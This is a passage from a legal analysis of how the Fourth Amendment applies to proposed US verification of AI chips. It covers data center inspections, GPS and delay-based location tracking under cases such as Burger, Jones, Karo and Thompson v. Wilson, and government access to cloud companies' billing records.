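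In a SCOTUSblog commentary, *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little wrote that the decision appeared to narrow the exception. Lower courts have not narrowed it much. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), a federal appeals court continued to apply *Burger* to massage businesses and held that closely regulated industries have no right to precompliance review, according to a summary by Midpage. In a 2025 case about tracking devices on lobster boats, another appeals court held that *Burger*'s second condition depends on whether the government needs to act without a warrant, not on whether it has chosen the least intrusive method, according to Casemine's *Thompson v. Wilson*.

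### Where inspection becomes criminal investigation

An administrative warrant is easy to get, so the government has a reason to seek one when it is really investigating a crime. In May 2025 it asked a federal court in Texas for an administrative warrant to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents search locked rooms at a business. The agents wanted to detain people who might be in the country unlawfully and to investigate whether the business regularly employed them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused to issue the warrant. He began his opinion, *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, by observing that such warrants traditionally let regulators inspect records or look for safety hazards.

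A 1981 appeals court decision, *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, supported the government's position. That court had approved a similar warrant for a restaurant, partly because employers then faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. Congress added civil and criminal penalties in 1986. According to Inside Privacy, Edison concluded that this change made the proposed search "inherently criminal", so the government needed probable cause and an ordinary search warrant. He also found the request far too broad, because it would have let agents look anywhere in the business for anyone they believed to be an unauthorized worker. He held that an administrative warrant cannot authorize the seizure of people. In June he turned down a second, similar application.

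The ruling could hinder chip inspections, because violating the 2018 export law can be a crime. On Edison's reasoning, a visit to find out whether a company has diverted its chips might also be inherently a criminal investigation. But criminal penalties alone do not make an inspection a criminal investigation. The Court in *Camara* acknowledged that cities enforce housing codes through criminal law and still allowed administrative warrants. In *Burger* it let police look for stolen car parts without a warrant. Edison's decision does not bind other judges, and its broader reasoning is hard to reconcile with those cases.

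His narrower objections are more persuasive. A housing inspector checks every building on a schedule for a known list of defects. The ICE agents wanted to enter one business, partly to investigate the employer, with few limits on where they could look or whom they could seize. They also had no statute authorizing the entry. Arnold & Porter's *People Are Not Documents* (2025) points out that immigration law lets agents question and arrest people but does not authorize them to enter private businesses. A chip inspection would be much easier to defend in court if Congress had authorized it, if a schedule or lottery had picked the site, and if inspectors could only count chips and read serial numbers. If officials chose the site because an informant had accused the owner of smuggling, the visit would closely resemble an ordinary criminal investigation.

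That line can still be unclear. Under *Barlow's*, an agency can base an administrative warrant on either a neutral plan or specific evidence of a violation, such as an employee's complaint. A report of missing chips might be evidence of both a bookkeeping violation and a crime. A cautious agency would get a criminal warrant once its main purpose was to gather evidence for a prosecution.

### Are AI data centers closely regulated?

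Data centers probably do not currently count as a "closely regulated" industry. They must follow fire codes, electrical codes and environmental rules, but so must many other large buildings, and the Court in *Patel* held that general rules of that kind are not enough. Federal rules specific to AI have mostly required reporting, and a company does not need a federal license to operate advanced chips in a US data center. Much of the work in data centers is also mundane, such as storing email and running payrolls.

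Supporters of inspections would start with *Dewey*, which allows for new industries with "enormous potential safety and health problems." They could argue that a cluster able to train a dangerous model is closer to a nuclear plant than to a hotel. The operator would answer that the danger comes from particular models, while the chips are general-purpose. The Court made a similar point in *Patel*, reasoning that hotels are not dangerous in themselves, even though criminals can misuse them like practically any business premises. The government would have a stronger case with a narrow definition that covered only the very largest AI clusters and excluded ordinary data centers.

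Export controls provide a second argument. According to *Burger*, the gun law in *Biswell* was meant to keep weapons moving "through regular channels and in a traceable manner" and away from undesirable buyers. Chip controls have nearly the same aim, but they mainly regulate shipments and transfers, so the argument applies more to companies that export chips than to those that run them domestically. Unlike a data center with no export license, a licensed exporter looks rather like Biswell, the pawnbroker who accepted a federal license along with its conditions.

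The government could also use *Burger*'s argument that a new trade is a branch of an old one. It might present advanced chips as part of the trade in military technology, which it has controlled for decades. The operator would say that a data center belongs to the business of renting out computers, which has no comparable history of warrantless inspections. A court could reasonably choose either comparison, but the operator's better describes what most data centers do.

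### Could Congress create the status?

Congress might pass a licensing law for large AI data centers that includes inspections. In his dissent in *Burger*, Justice Brennan objected to using an inspection rule to prove that an industry is closely regulated and therefore open to inspection, which he called "obvious bootstrapping." He argued that, apart from the inspections, New York required little of junkyards beyond registration and record-keeping, and that New York City also regulated locksmiths, laundries and bowling alleys. In *Patel*, the majority remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not claimed that its inspection rule by itself made hotels closely regulated.

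An inspection clause alone would probably fail in court, but a recent statute can still provide most of the legal basis for inspections. The Gun Control Act was four years old when the Court upheld inspections under it, and New York had added junkyard inspections to its law three years before officers inspected Burger's yard. Congress would have the best chance if it made inspections part of a fuller system, so that companies knew what regulation they were accepting when they entered the business. That system would include a license to run a large cluster, security standards, rules on reselling chips, and a duty to report thefts.

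It would be harder to argue that a company had accepted inspections if it built its data center before the law passed. The Court in *Barlow's* refused to infer consent merely from doing business, and most operators would have little choice but to apply for the new license. But the Court in *Dewey* cared more about how thorough and regular the regulation was than about whether the quarry's owners had chosen to be regulated.

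Justice Rehnquist agreed with the result in *Dewey* because much of the quarry was visible from outside, but he had a deeper objection to the majority's reasoning. He wrote that Congress had regulated illegal drugs heavily for longer than it had regulated mines, yet the Court would never allow warrantless searches of any property that officials thought might contain drugs. If heavy regulation were enough, Congress could remove the warrant requirement wherever it passed enough rules. The majority would have to answer that mining is a lawful business with its own safety standards. The same would be true of running a data center, as long as the inspections checked how companies run it and weren't only meant to catch smugglers.

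A licensing law would still have to meet *Burger*'s three conditions. National security would easily count as a substantial interest. It is harder to show that warrantless inspections are necessary just to count chips. At eight chips to a server, 50,000 chips fill 6,250 servers, which nobody can hide in the time it takes an inspector to get a warrant. An operator missing a few hundred chips might borrow replacements, but *Patel* suggests that a surprise inspection with a warrant would be enough to address that. The case for warrantless inspection is stronger for verifying workloads, because an operator could stop a forbidden training run or delete its logs in minutes.

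To meet the third condition, Congress could copy the mining law and set the number of visits and what inspectors may examine. The June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act does neither. Applying the draft's flexible wording to data centers in the United States would give officials the kind of discretion that led the Supreme Court to reject warrantless inspections under the workplace-safety law.

Congress could also avoid much of this dispute by requiring an inspection before a large data center opens. In *See*, the Court declined to question licensing programs that require inspections before a business operates or a product goes on sale, and left courts to judge each program on its reasonableness. An operator who refused inspection would not get a license, but officials would not enter by force. This would work less well for data centers already running, and an initial inspection would not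 detect chips that went missing later.

### Counting 50,000 chips

Suppose Congress has required large data centers to register their AI chips and has authorized the Commerce Department to check the registers. A company in Virginia has registered 50,000 chips. Two officials arrive to count them, and the manager refuses to let them in. The officials' legal authority determines what happens next.

Officials who have neither a warrant nor a valid law that lets them enter without one need the company's consent. The company might agree on conditions, such as that an employee escorts them, that they take no photographs, and that they stay out of one hall. If it refuses, they have to leave, and under *Camara* and *See* the government cannot punish it for insisting on a warrant. The landlord of a shared data center can admit officials to the corridors, but probably not to a tenant's locked cage.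 In *Camara*, even the city did not claim that the building manager's permission covered the tenant's rooms. These cases also do not settle how voluntary a company's consent is when it fears losing an export license if it refuses.

To get an **administrative warrant**, the officials go to a federal judge, and they can do so without notifying the company. They show the judge the statute and a neutral plan, such as a yearly visit to every site with more than 10,000 chips, and explain how this site fits it. They do not need to suspect that any chips are missing. A careful warrant would let them count chips and compare serial numbers during working hours, but not copy files or examine models. They can then return without warning, and the company has to admit them. If it refuses again, the court can hold it in contempt. The company can also challenge the order, as Bill Barlow did when he turned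 the inspector away a second time and sued, but it risks contempt if it loses.

**A *Burger*-type statute.** Suppose Congress has passed a detailed licensing law with regular warrantless inspections, and courts accept large AI data centers as closely regulated. The officials were entitled to enter when they first arrived, so the company can be punished for refusing. However, the officials still may not be able to force their way in. In *Colonnade*, the Court disapproved of a forced search because the liquor law fined owners who refused entry and did not authorize agents to break in. If Congress copied the mining law, the officials would leave and sue, and the company could ask the judge to protect its trade secrets before the count began. Once inside, the officials could report stolen chips they found during a proper count, and prosecutors could use the evidence, as they did against Burger.

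This kind of law also carries a risk for the government. If a court later decides that data centers are more like hotels, it could strike down the warrantless inspections, and companies that had refused entry would have a good defense. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring officials to get an administrative warrant whenever an operator objects, which would be a small burden for a count of chips.

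**A criminal warrant.** Finally, suppose an employee tells investigators that the company shipped 2,000 of its registered chips to a forbidden buyer and altered its records to hide the loss. Agents put the employee's account and any supporting evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause. The warrant must describe what the agents may look for, such as the 2,000 serial numbers, shipping records and messages about the sale. It might also authorize a full count of the company's chips, since a shortfall would itself be evidence.

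With this warrant, the agents can force their way in if the manager refuses them entry, and take away the chips and computers it covers. The company gets no hearing beforehand. Afterward, it can ask a court to return its property or, if prosecutors bring charges, to exclude the evidence. By then, investigators may have held the machines for months, and will have seen whatever data on them the warrant let them search.

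## Court rulings on compulsory tracking devices

A location check could replace some inspections because it can show which country a chip is in without anyone entering a building. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a law that requires a whole industry to carry trackers. The closest precedents are a case about police tracking one car and a few appeals court decisions about trackers on boats and trucks.

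### A tracker on a car

Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, who ran a nightclub in Washington, D.C., of dealing cocaine. They got a warrant that required them to put a GPS device on his wife's Jeep within ten days and inside the District. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so they had no valid warrant for the four weeks of tracking that followed. Case Clips (2012), a digest from Indiana's courts, reports that the data tied Jones to a house holding $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine. He received a life sentence.

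The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* explains that all nine Justices agreed the government had searched Jones but disagreed about what counted as the search. In *US v. Jones*, Scalia (2012) wrote for a majority of five that the officers had physically occupied private property to get information. Justice Alito, writing for four, thought the long monitoring was the search, whether or not anyone had touched the car. Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority, agreed with both explanations.

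The Court did not decide whether such a search could be reasonable without a warrant, because the government had raised that argument too late. A regulator can therefore still concede under *Jones* that its tracking is a search and argue that the search is reasonable.

Alito also pointed out a gap in the majority's theory. If the government required or persuaded carmakers to build a GPS device into every car, no officer would trespass on anything, so a rule about trespass would not protect drivers. The majority replied that purely electronic tracking would still have to pass the *Katz* test, which asks whether the government has violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. The owner of a chip with location verification built in at the factory would be in the same position as Alito's drivers.

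### Lobster boats

Frank Thompson, a fifth-generation lobsterman, fishes off Vinalhaven, Maine. In March 2022 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states jointly regulate fishing, told its members to require GPS trackers on lobster boats with federal permits. The commission wanted to keep right whales from getting tangled in fishing lines, improve estimates of lobster stocks and help officers find gear far offshore. Maine adopted the rule in 2023 and sent out the devices.

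Each tracker records the boat's position once a minute when the boat is moving and once every six hours when it is docked or moored. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*, the commission chose one minute because less frequent readings would not show whether a boat was hauling traps or passing through. The tracker also keeps recording when the owner takes the family out for the day. An owner who breaks the rule risks a fine of at least $100 and a suspended license.

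Thompson and four other lobstermen sued in January 2024. The trial judge dismissed the case but wrote that the intrusion would be "inimical" to the Fourth Amendment if not for *Burger*, the 1987 junkyard case that permits some warrantless searches of closely regulated industries. He encouraged the lobstermen to appeal, but only Thompson did. In *Thompson v. Wilson*, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against him in November 2025.

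Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that lobster fishing was a closely regulated industry and that Maine had a substantial interest in conserving it. On appeal, Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about close regulation, but the court refused to allow it. The judges therefore did not decide whether lobster fishing is closely regulated. They considered only whether the rule met *Burger*'s other two conditions, that warrantless searches be necessary and that the rules adequately substitute for a warrant.

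On whether the tracking was necessary, Thompson proposed tracking boats only in federal waters or taking fewer readings. The court answered that these would also be warrantless searches, "just ones more suited to his preferences." Maine needed some form of warrantless search, and its chosen method only had to serve its goals reasonably. The judges also worried that letting owners switch the devices off or report their own positions would distort the data.

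The last condition was harder to meet, because a warrant normally limits when and where officers can search, and this search never stopped while a boat was in the water. The First Circuit acknowledged that constant tracking tested the limits of *Burger*. But it thought automation also removed a danger, because a tracker works the same way on every boat and involves no discretion that could be abused. The tracker relays "time and position data only" and does not authorize anyone to look around the cabin. Limiting tracking to business hours would not work, since lobstermen can haul traps at almost any hour. The court set aside the Supreme Court's rulings on police tracking because they were criminal cases.

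The reasoning about automation and narrow data would help the government defend a chip tracker. But a data center operator would dispute that its industry is closely regulated, and would have a good chance of winning. If it won, *Burger* would not apply, and under *Patel*, the hotel case, the government would generally have to offer precompliance review, which lets the operator take its objections to a neutral official before the checks begin. This would be a small burden on the government, since a few weeks' delay would rarely matter for chips that stay in place for years.

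### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Thompson's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case in March 2026. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that the federal appeals courts had split over how far property rights limit regulatory searches. It placed the First and Tenth Circuits on one side. The Tenth had applied *Burger* to a kennel on a family's homestead without any separate test for trespass. On the other side it placed two decisions:

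- In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit allowed warrantless inspections of day cares in private homes, but only during operating hours and in the rooms the children used.
- In *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that parking officers searched cars when they chalked the tires. It refused to apply *Burger*, because the exception covers industries and not objects such as cars.

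Maine replied that there was no split, because *Rush* depended on the particular facts of home day cares and *Taylor* involved city parking, which is not a closely regulated industry. Maine also argued that Thompson had raised the trespass theory too late, noting that his 43-page opening brief in the appeals court did not contain the word "trespass".

Maine was right that neither court had created a separate trespass test for closely regulated industries, but *Rush* is harder to dismiss. The Pacific Legal Foundation pointed out in its *Petitioner's Reply Brief* that the Ninth Circuit had protected a regulated business outside its working hours and working areas, while Maine tracks a boat on a family outing as closely as one hauling traps. Maine's lawyers had cited the long history of officials boarding ships without suspicion. The foundation replied that those visits were occasional and that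 nobody had required captains to report their location every minute. The tracking of personal trips was Thompson's best point, but it would do little for most chip owners, because servers in data centers have no comparable personal use.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, and a small-business organization filed a brief arguing that forcing Thompson to install and power the device was a seizure of his boat as well as a search. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), a case about deputies who helped a landlord haul away a mobile home, the Supreme Court had held that taking property can be a seizure even if it invades no one's privacy. In *Loretto* (1982), a case about cable television equipment on a New York apartment building, it had treated even a small permanent occupation of property as a serious interference with the owner's rights. Cato argued that *Burger*, which excuses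 some searches, does not excuse seizures.

Maine answered only that nobody had raised this argument in the lower courts. It could have made a better argument from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Karo* (1984), about a radio beeper that drug agents had hidden in a can of chemicals. The Court held that the beeper did not seize the can because it did not meaningfully interfere with the owner's possession. It reasoned that if taking up space were enough, any unwanted object would be a seizure. Thompson has a stronger case than the can's owner did, since he must keep his device powered and may not remove it. Cato's theory would be weak for a location feature inside a chip, which takes up no extra room, unless a failed check also disabled the chip.

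Cato also argued that an exception to the warrant rule should not give the government more than a warrant would. Federal rules limit a tracking warrant to 45 days and Maine's law limits one to 60, but Thompson's tracker has no end date. Federal judges can extend a tracking warrant for good cause, which weakens the comparison somewhat. But officers must justify each extension to a judge, and nobody has to do that under Maine's tracker rule.

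The Supreme Court showed some interest in the case. Maine had waived its right to respond, but the docket, *No. 25-1105* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on June 3. The Court declined to hear the case on October 5. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reported that the rule covers about 1,200 permit holders in Maine. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the First Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region, which has few of the country's largest data centers.

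### Charter boats and trucks

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was much more skeptical of tracking in 2023, when it struck down a federal requirement for charter fishing boats in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. Department of Commerce*. Boats in the Gulf of Mexico had to carry devices that reported their position at least once an hour. The owners had to pay for the devices, which kept reporting when the boats had no customers aboard.

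The court struck down the tracking requirement for charter boats mainly because the fishing statute did not authorize it and the Commerce Department had neither justified its cost nor properly answered boat owners' privacy objections. The judges added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, and they doubted that charter fishing was a closely regulated industry.

The Fifth Circuit's last remark would help a chip owner in Texas, but the rest of its ruling would be of little use. The Chip Security Act would expressly authorize location checks, and the June 2026 draft's limits on court review might prevent the owner from complaining that Commerce had ignored objections. The owner could still bring the constitutional claim, but the Fifth Circuit only hinted, though strongly, at how it would rule on that.

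In 2016, the Seventh Circuit upheld a federal rule requiring electronic tracking of trucks. Federal law limits how many hours truckers may drive, and some had falsified their paper logs. Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require electronic loggers connected to the engine. The devices record the truck's location once an hour on the road and whenever the driver's duty status changes. The recorded location is accurate to within about a mile, or about ten miles during personal trips. A drivers' association called this an unreasonable search. The court ruled that trucking was closely regulated and that the rule satisfied the *Burger* test.

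The driver and the trucking company keep the records from truck loggers, and government inspectors see them at a roadside stop or an audit rather than through a constant feed. The Seventh Circuit therefore focused on the moment when an official examines the data, while both sides in the Maine case treated the tracking itself as the search. Congress could apply the trucking design to chips by leaving location records with the operator until an official has a reason to ask for them. That would be easier to defend than a permanent feed to the Commerce Department, but a dishonest operator would have more opportunity to tamper with the records.

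### How much a timing check reveals

A GPS device locates itself using satellite signals, which chips in a data center often cannot receive and a smuggler could fake. A delay-based check needs no satellite signal because it times a chip's reply to a server at a known location.

The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip answered. Signals travel through fiber at 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

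The result is a limit on distance, not a position. Indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing all add time, so a chip can easily seem farther away than it is. A smuggler cannot make it seem much closer, because the signal cannot outrun light. (Radio links and some newer fibers are faster than ordinary fiber. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in empty space, which would stretch the limit for a ten-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometers.)

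Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply within ten milliseconds rules China out. The chip could still be in Indonesia rather than Malaysia, because much of Indonesia is also within range. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The method works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond, and ordinary network delays alone could easily take that long.

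The Maine tracker locates a boat to within 100 meters, and a phone can often give a more precise location. A circle with a 1,000-kilometer radius covers about 100 million times the area of one with a 100-meter radius.

| Tracker | Precision | Readings | Who receives them | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police GPS in *Jones* | 50 to 100 feet | Almost continuous for 28 days | Police | A search |
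| Lobster boats | 100 meters | Every minute moving, every six hours docked | Fisheries database shared by Atlantic states | Upheld |
| Charter boats | GPS position | At least hourly | Federal fisheries officials | Struck down, mainly on other grounds |
| Truck loggers | About a mile, or ten miles in personal use | Hourly while driving, and at changes of duty | Trucking company, then inspectors | Upheld |
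| Timing check on a chip | Up to 1,000 kilometers for a ten-millisecond reply | Not yet set | Chipmaker or government | No ruling |

A timing check would reveal a little more than the chip's distance from the server. Whoever runs the server would also learn the chip's identity, when it was online and usually its internet address, which can point to a company or a city. If Commerce already has a register of chip locations, though, the check would mostly confirm what the owner has told it.

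### Applying these cases to chips

Much would depend on whether the chip already had the location feature when the company bought it. *Jones* covers a device that agents attach to property someone already owns. The majority distinguished *Karo* because the buyer in that case had accepted the can "beeper and all." A company that buys a chip with a disclosed location feature has accepted the feature even more clearly, so it would probably have no trespass claim, only a claim under *Katz*.

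A mandatory software update to chips already in use would be easier to challenge. In 2015 the FBI used software that made suspects' computers send the bureau their internet addresses. Several appeals courts held that this was a search, even though no agent had touched the machines. An order to install location software on a company's existing servers would look fairly similar, except that the company would know about it and could object.

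The *Katz* argument would be weak for most chips. Courts worry about long-term tracking because a car or phone travels with its owner, and a month of location data can reveal visits to a doctor, a church or a lover. That concern also helps explain the *Chatrie* ruling on phone location data. The location of a server bolted into a rack doesn't reveal anyone's movements, though it can still be commercially sensitive. Thompson called his choice of fishing grounds the equivalent of a trade secret, and an AI company might feel the same about where it is building its next cluster. But a company that has told the power utility, the landlord and the county about a large building would struggle to claim that the building's country is private.

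Tracking a single powerful processor in someone's home calls for more care. In *Karo*, the Court held that agents need a warrant to use a beeper to learn that an object is inside a private house if they could not have learned this from outside. A location estimate covering half of Southeast Asia would not reveal that a processor is in a particular house, but a GPS reading accurate to a few meters would, and an internet address that a broadband company can match to a household might.

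A chipmaker may run the servers for these checks and keep the results. The third-party doctrine might then defeat the chip owner's Fourth Amendment claim. But if federal law required the checks, the chipmaker would look much like a government agent.

### Chips abroad

Most of the chips that Congress wants to track would be outside the United States. The leading case on searches abroad, *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), involved a Mexican citizen whom American drug agents suspected of leading a smuggling ring. While he was in jail in California, agents working with Mexican police searched his homes in Mexicali and San Felipe without an American warrant.

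The Supreme Court read "the people" in the Fourth Amendment to mean members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country. It found that a few days in jail against the suspect's will did not create such a connection. Justice Kennedy supplied a needed fifth vote but put less weight on the phrase "the people". He stressed that requiring American warrants would be impractical in a country with different judges and ideas of privacy.

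A Malaysian cloud company with no American presence would therefore probably have no Fourth Amendment claim if the Commerce Department tracked its chips. Simply buying an American product is unlikely to count as a sufficient connection to the United States, though the Supreme Court has never defined exactly what does. The company could refuse to buy the chips or ask its own government to object.

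American companies keep some Fourth Amendment protection overseas. Appeals courts have held that the government must act reasonably when it searches an American's property abroad, but does not need a warrant. Protection could also depend on the company's structure. In a 2020 free-speech case about groups that fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that foreign affiliates of American organizations have no First Amendment rights abroad, because they are legally separate from their American partners. By the same logic, an American firm's Malaysian subsidiary might have no Fourth Amendment rights in a data center it owns, while the parent company would have some in a data center it owns directly.

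If Congress extended the Chip Security Act's checks to chips in Virginia, the cases about boats and trucks would matter far more.

### The privacy dispute over the Chip Security Act

Critics have mostly attacked chip tracking as a security risk, not as an unlawful search. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips should have no back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use them. The company rejected comparisons with features that locate a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, but the episode showed why a chipmaker might fear losing customers over such features even if nobody misuses them.

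Others object to the scope. The export categories in the 2025 Senate bill were broad enough to include some high-end gaming cards, which people keep in their homes. A location system might also expand to monitor more than location, particularly since the bill directed the Commerce Department to study workload verification as well.

Supporters reply that a timing check needs only a signed answer from the chip, and does not require reading the customer's data or giving anyone the power to switch the chip off. The later House drafts also specify that they do not require a kill switch. Rep. Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, has argued that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's products. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location partly from response delays.

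These replies are convincing about a timing check but less so about the Act, because its drafts let Commerce choose other methods. Nvidia's software also differs from a mandate, since customers decide whether to install it. Courts may not act on fears about how a tracker could later be used. In *Karo* the Court refused to treat a potential invasion of privacy as a search, and compared an unmonitored beeper to a powerful microphone that a policeman carries but never turns on. In Maine, the lobstermen alleged that their trackers could record sound, but the trial judge dismissed the point because the record showed that the devices collected only time and position. Anyone who wants a guarantee that chip checks will stay coarse and infrequent would need Congress to write those limits into law.

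### Trackers hidden in shipments

American agents have also tracked AI chips without telling the buyers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that authorities had placed trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China, including Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, according to a person Reuters interviewed, the boxes had large trackers on them, and smaller ones were hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Smugglers seem to have known about the trackers, since court papers from a chip-smuggling case describe one suspect telling another to check servers for them.

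Even after *Jones*, agents do not need a warrant for every one of these devices, for reasons the Court gave in *Karo*. In 1980 drug agents learned that James Karo and others had ordered 50 gallons of ether to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the consent of the seller, a government informant, agents replaced one can with their own, which contained a beeper, and followed it for months between houses and storage lockers. The Court held that planting the beeper violated nobody's rights, because the buyers did not yet own the can or the ether. Handing over the can was not a search either, since an unmonitored beeper conveys no information.

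If a server maker agrees to a tracker before the sale, the buyer is in Karo's position. If agents open the carton without the maker's consent while the maker still owns the servers, the maker can object, but the smuggler probably cannot. Once an American reseller owns the servers, an agent who hides a tracker in them is doing what the police did to Jones's Jeep. The answer may therefore depend on the sales contract, which usually specifies when ownership passes. Customs officers can open outgoing cargo at the border without a warrant, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether they may leave a tracker in it.

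Agents must also consider where they read the signal. In an earlier beeper case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed them to follow a drum of chloroform along public roads, where anyone could have watched it. Later cases cast doubt on long tracking of people, but tracking a pallet of servers for a day or two reveals little about the driver's life. Agents need a warrant to track a device inside a private home, but the rule for warehouses is less certain. The Court found no illegal search when the beeper in *Karo* led agents to a storage facility, partly because it could not show which locker held the ether, and they found the locker by smell. A modern tracker might identify the exact unit, which would give the renter a much better argument. Under *Verdugo-Urquidez*, a foreign buyer with no American ties has little basis to object to tracking once the shipment arrives.

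Agents often have good reason to get a warrant anyway. The Court in *Karo* advised them to get one because they may not know in advance whether a shipment will go to a warehouse or somebody's garage. If they have real evidence that a shipment is headed for a forbidden buyer, they can probably show probable cause. Skipping the warrant will not necessarily ruin the case, though. The Court held that the agents in *Karo* violated the Fourth Amendment by monitoring the can inside a house in Taos, New Mexico, but it let prosecutors use the cocaine found there because the agents' other evidence was enough to justify the search.

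## Court rulings on company records and observation from outside

The government can learn a lot about AI development without tracking a chip or entering a building. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, utilities know how much power each building draws, and anyone with an aircraft can photograph a large data center. For decades the Supreme Court treated most such information as unprotected by the Fourth Amendment. Since 2018 it has made exceptions for phone location records, most recently in June 2026, and the justices disagree about how much other digital information those exceptions will cover.

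### Bank records and telephone numbers

In January 1973, firefighters at a burning warehouse in Kathleen, Georgia, found an illegal distillery. Federal agents subpoenaed the two banks used by Mitch Miller, who rented the warehouse, and the banks handed over his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment claim. The Court reasoned that these were the banks' own business records, and that anyone who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will tell the government. (The 2020 case of the same name, about Google's file scans, is unrelated.)

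Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to telephones. A man who had robbed a woman in Baltimore began calling her at home. Without a warrant, the police had the telephone company record the numbers a suspect dialed, and one of them was hers. The Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that this was not a search, because callers know they must give the company a number before it can connect them. The company did not record what anyone said. Similarly, a cloud company has to know how many chips a customer wants and where to send the bill, but not what the customer's model has learned.

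Congress restored some privacy for bank customers in 1978 with a law that generally requires the government to notify them before it gets their records. The law covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so an AI company could not use it.

### Phone locations

The Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had used a court order that required less than probable cause to get records of the cell sites a suspect's phone connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It distinguished them from bank records and dialed numbers because they reveal nearly everywhere a person goes, and because people do not really choose to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and few people can do without one.

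The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a robbery in May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. A magistrate issued a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History records, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first listed, without names, the 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them and got two hours of their movements, including movements outside the 150-meter radius. They then picked three and got their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

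The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can be private. She noted that agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. The Court also gave weight to officers' ability to choose any two hours from a complete record. It therefore held that police conduct a search whenever they get a person's phone location records, however short the period.

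The government also pointed out that users had to switch Location History on. Kagan replied that Google prompted them repeatedly, often warning that their devices would not otherwise "work correctly", and that almost everything people do on a phone requires opting in to something. She compared Location History to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court plainly assumed that the Fourth Amendment protects those files, though it did not have to decide the question. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises technology companies and filed a brief in the case, predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a customer treats it as his own. The firm adds that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law.

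Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would drop both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked instead whether the records were Chatrie's property. He considered them Chatrie's "effects" because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, and Google had promised to keep others out. In his view, people still own the data they leave with Google, just as they still own a car after handing the keys to a valet.

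Justice Alito, dissenting, compared Google to a travel agency that keeps notes on a customer's trips and could always be made to produce them. He argued that even if Chatrie owned the files, he did not own the historical facts in them, and that the police had received only a spreadsheet of facts. He also thought the majority could not explain why location records deserve more protection than bank records, which can show which clinics someone visits and which churches they give to. He feared that courts would soon require warrants for Amazon purchases and Google searches.

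The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" at the second and third steps, but it did not specify how. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought those steps clearly unlawful. She noted that the police first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the number only because Google insisted. Even if the lower court agrees with her, it may still allow the evidence, as the trial judge did.

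### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Under these rulings, the government probably does not need a warrant to get a cloud company's basic business records, including customers' names, payments and chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour). The company creates these records to run its business, as Miller's banks did, and is a party to every transaction in them.

The number of chip-hours on an invoice can show whether a customer had enough computing power to cross a regulatory threshold. A customer that rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days buys 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the customer can perform no more than about 8 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could tell from the invoice alone that the customer had stayed below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023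 executive order. If the customer had rented the chips for a year, the regulator could tell only that crossing the threshold was possible, because the customer might have used the chips to answer questions from users rather than train a model.

Most of what persuaded the Court in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* is missing when a company rents chips:

- An invoice for chips does not track a person's movements or reveal anyone's friends, religion or illnesses.
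- The customer has negotiated a contract and knows that the supplier will meter what it uses. Renting thousands of chips is also not something people must do to take part in ordinary life, even if a start-up has no affordable alternative.
- Customers do not use the supplier's billing records as a diary.

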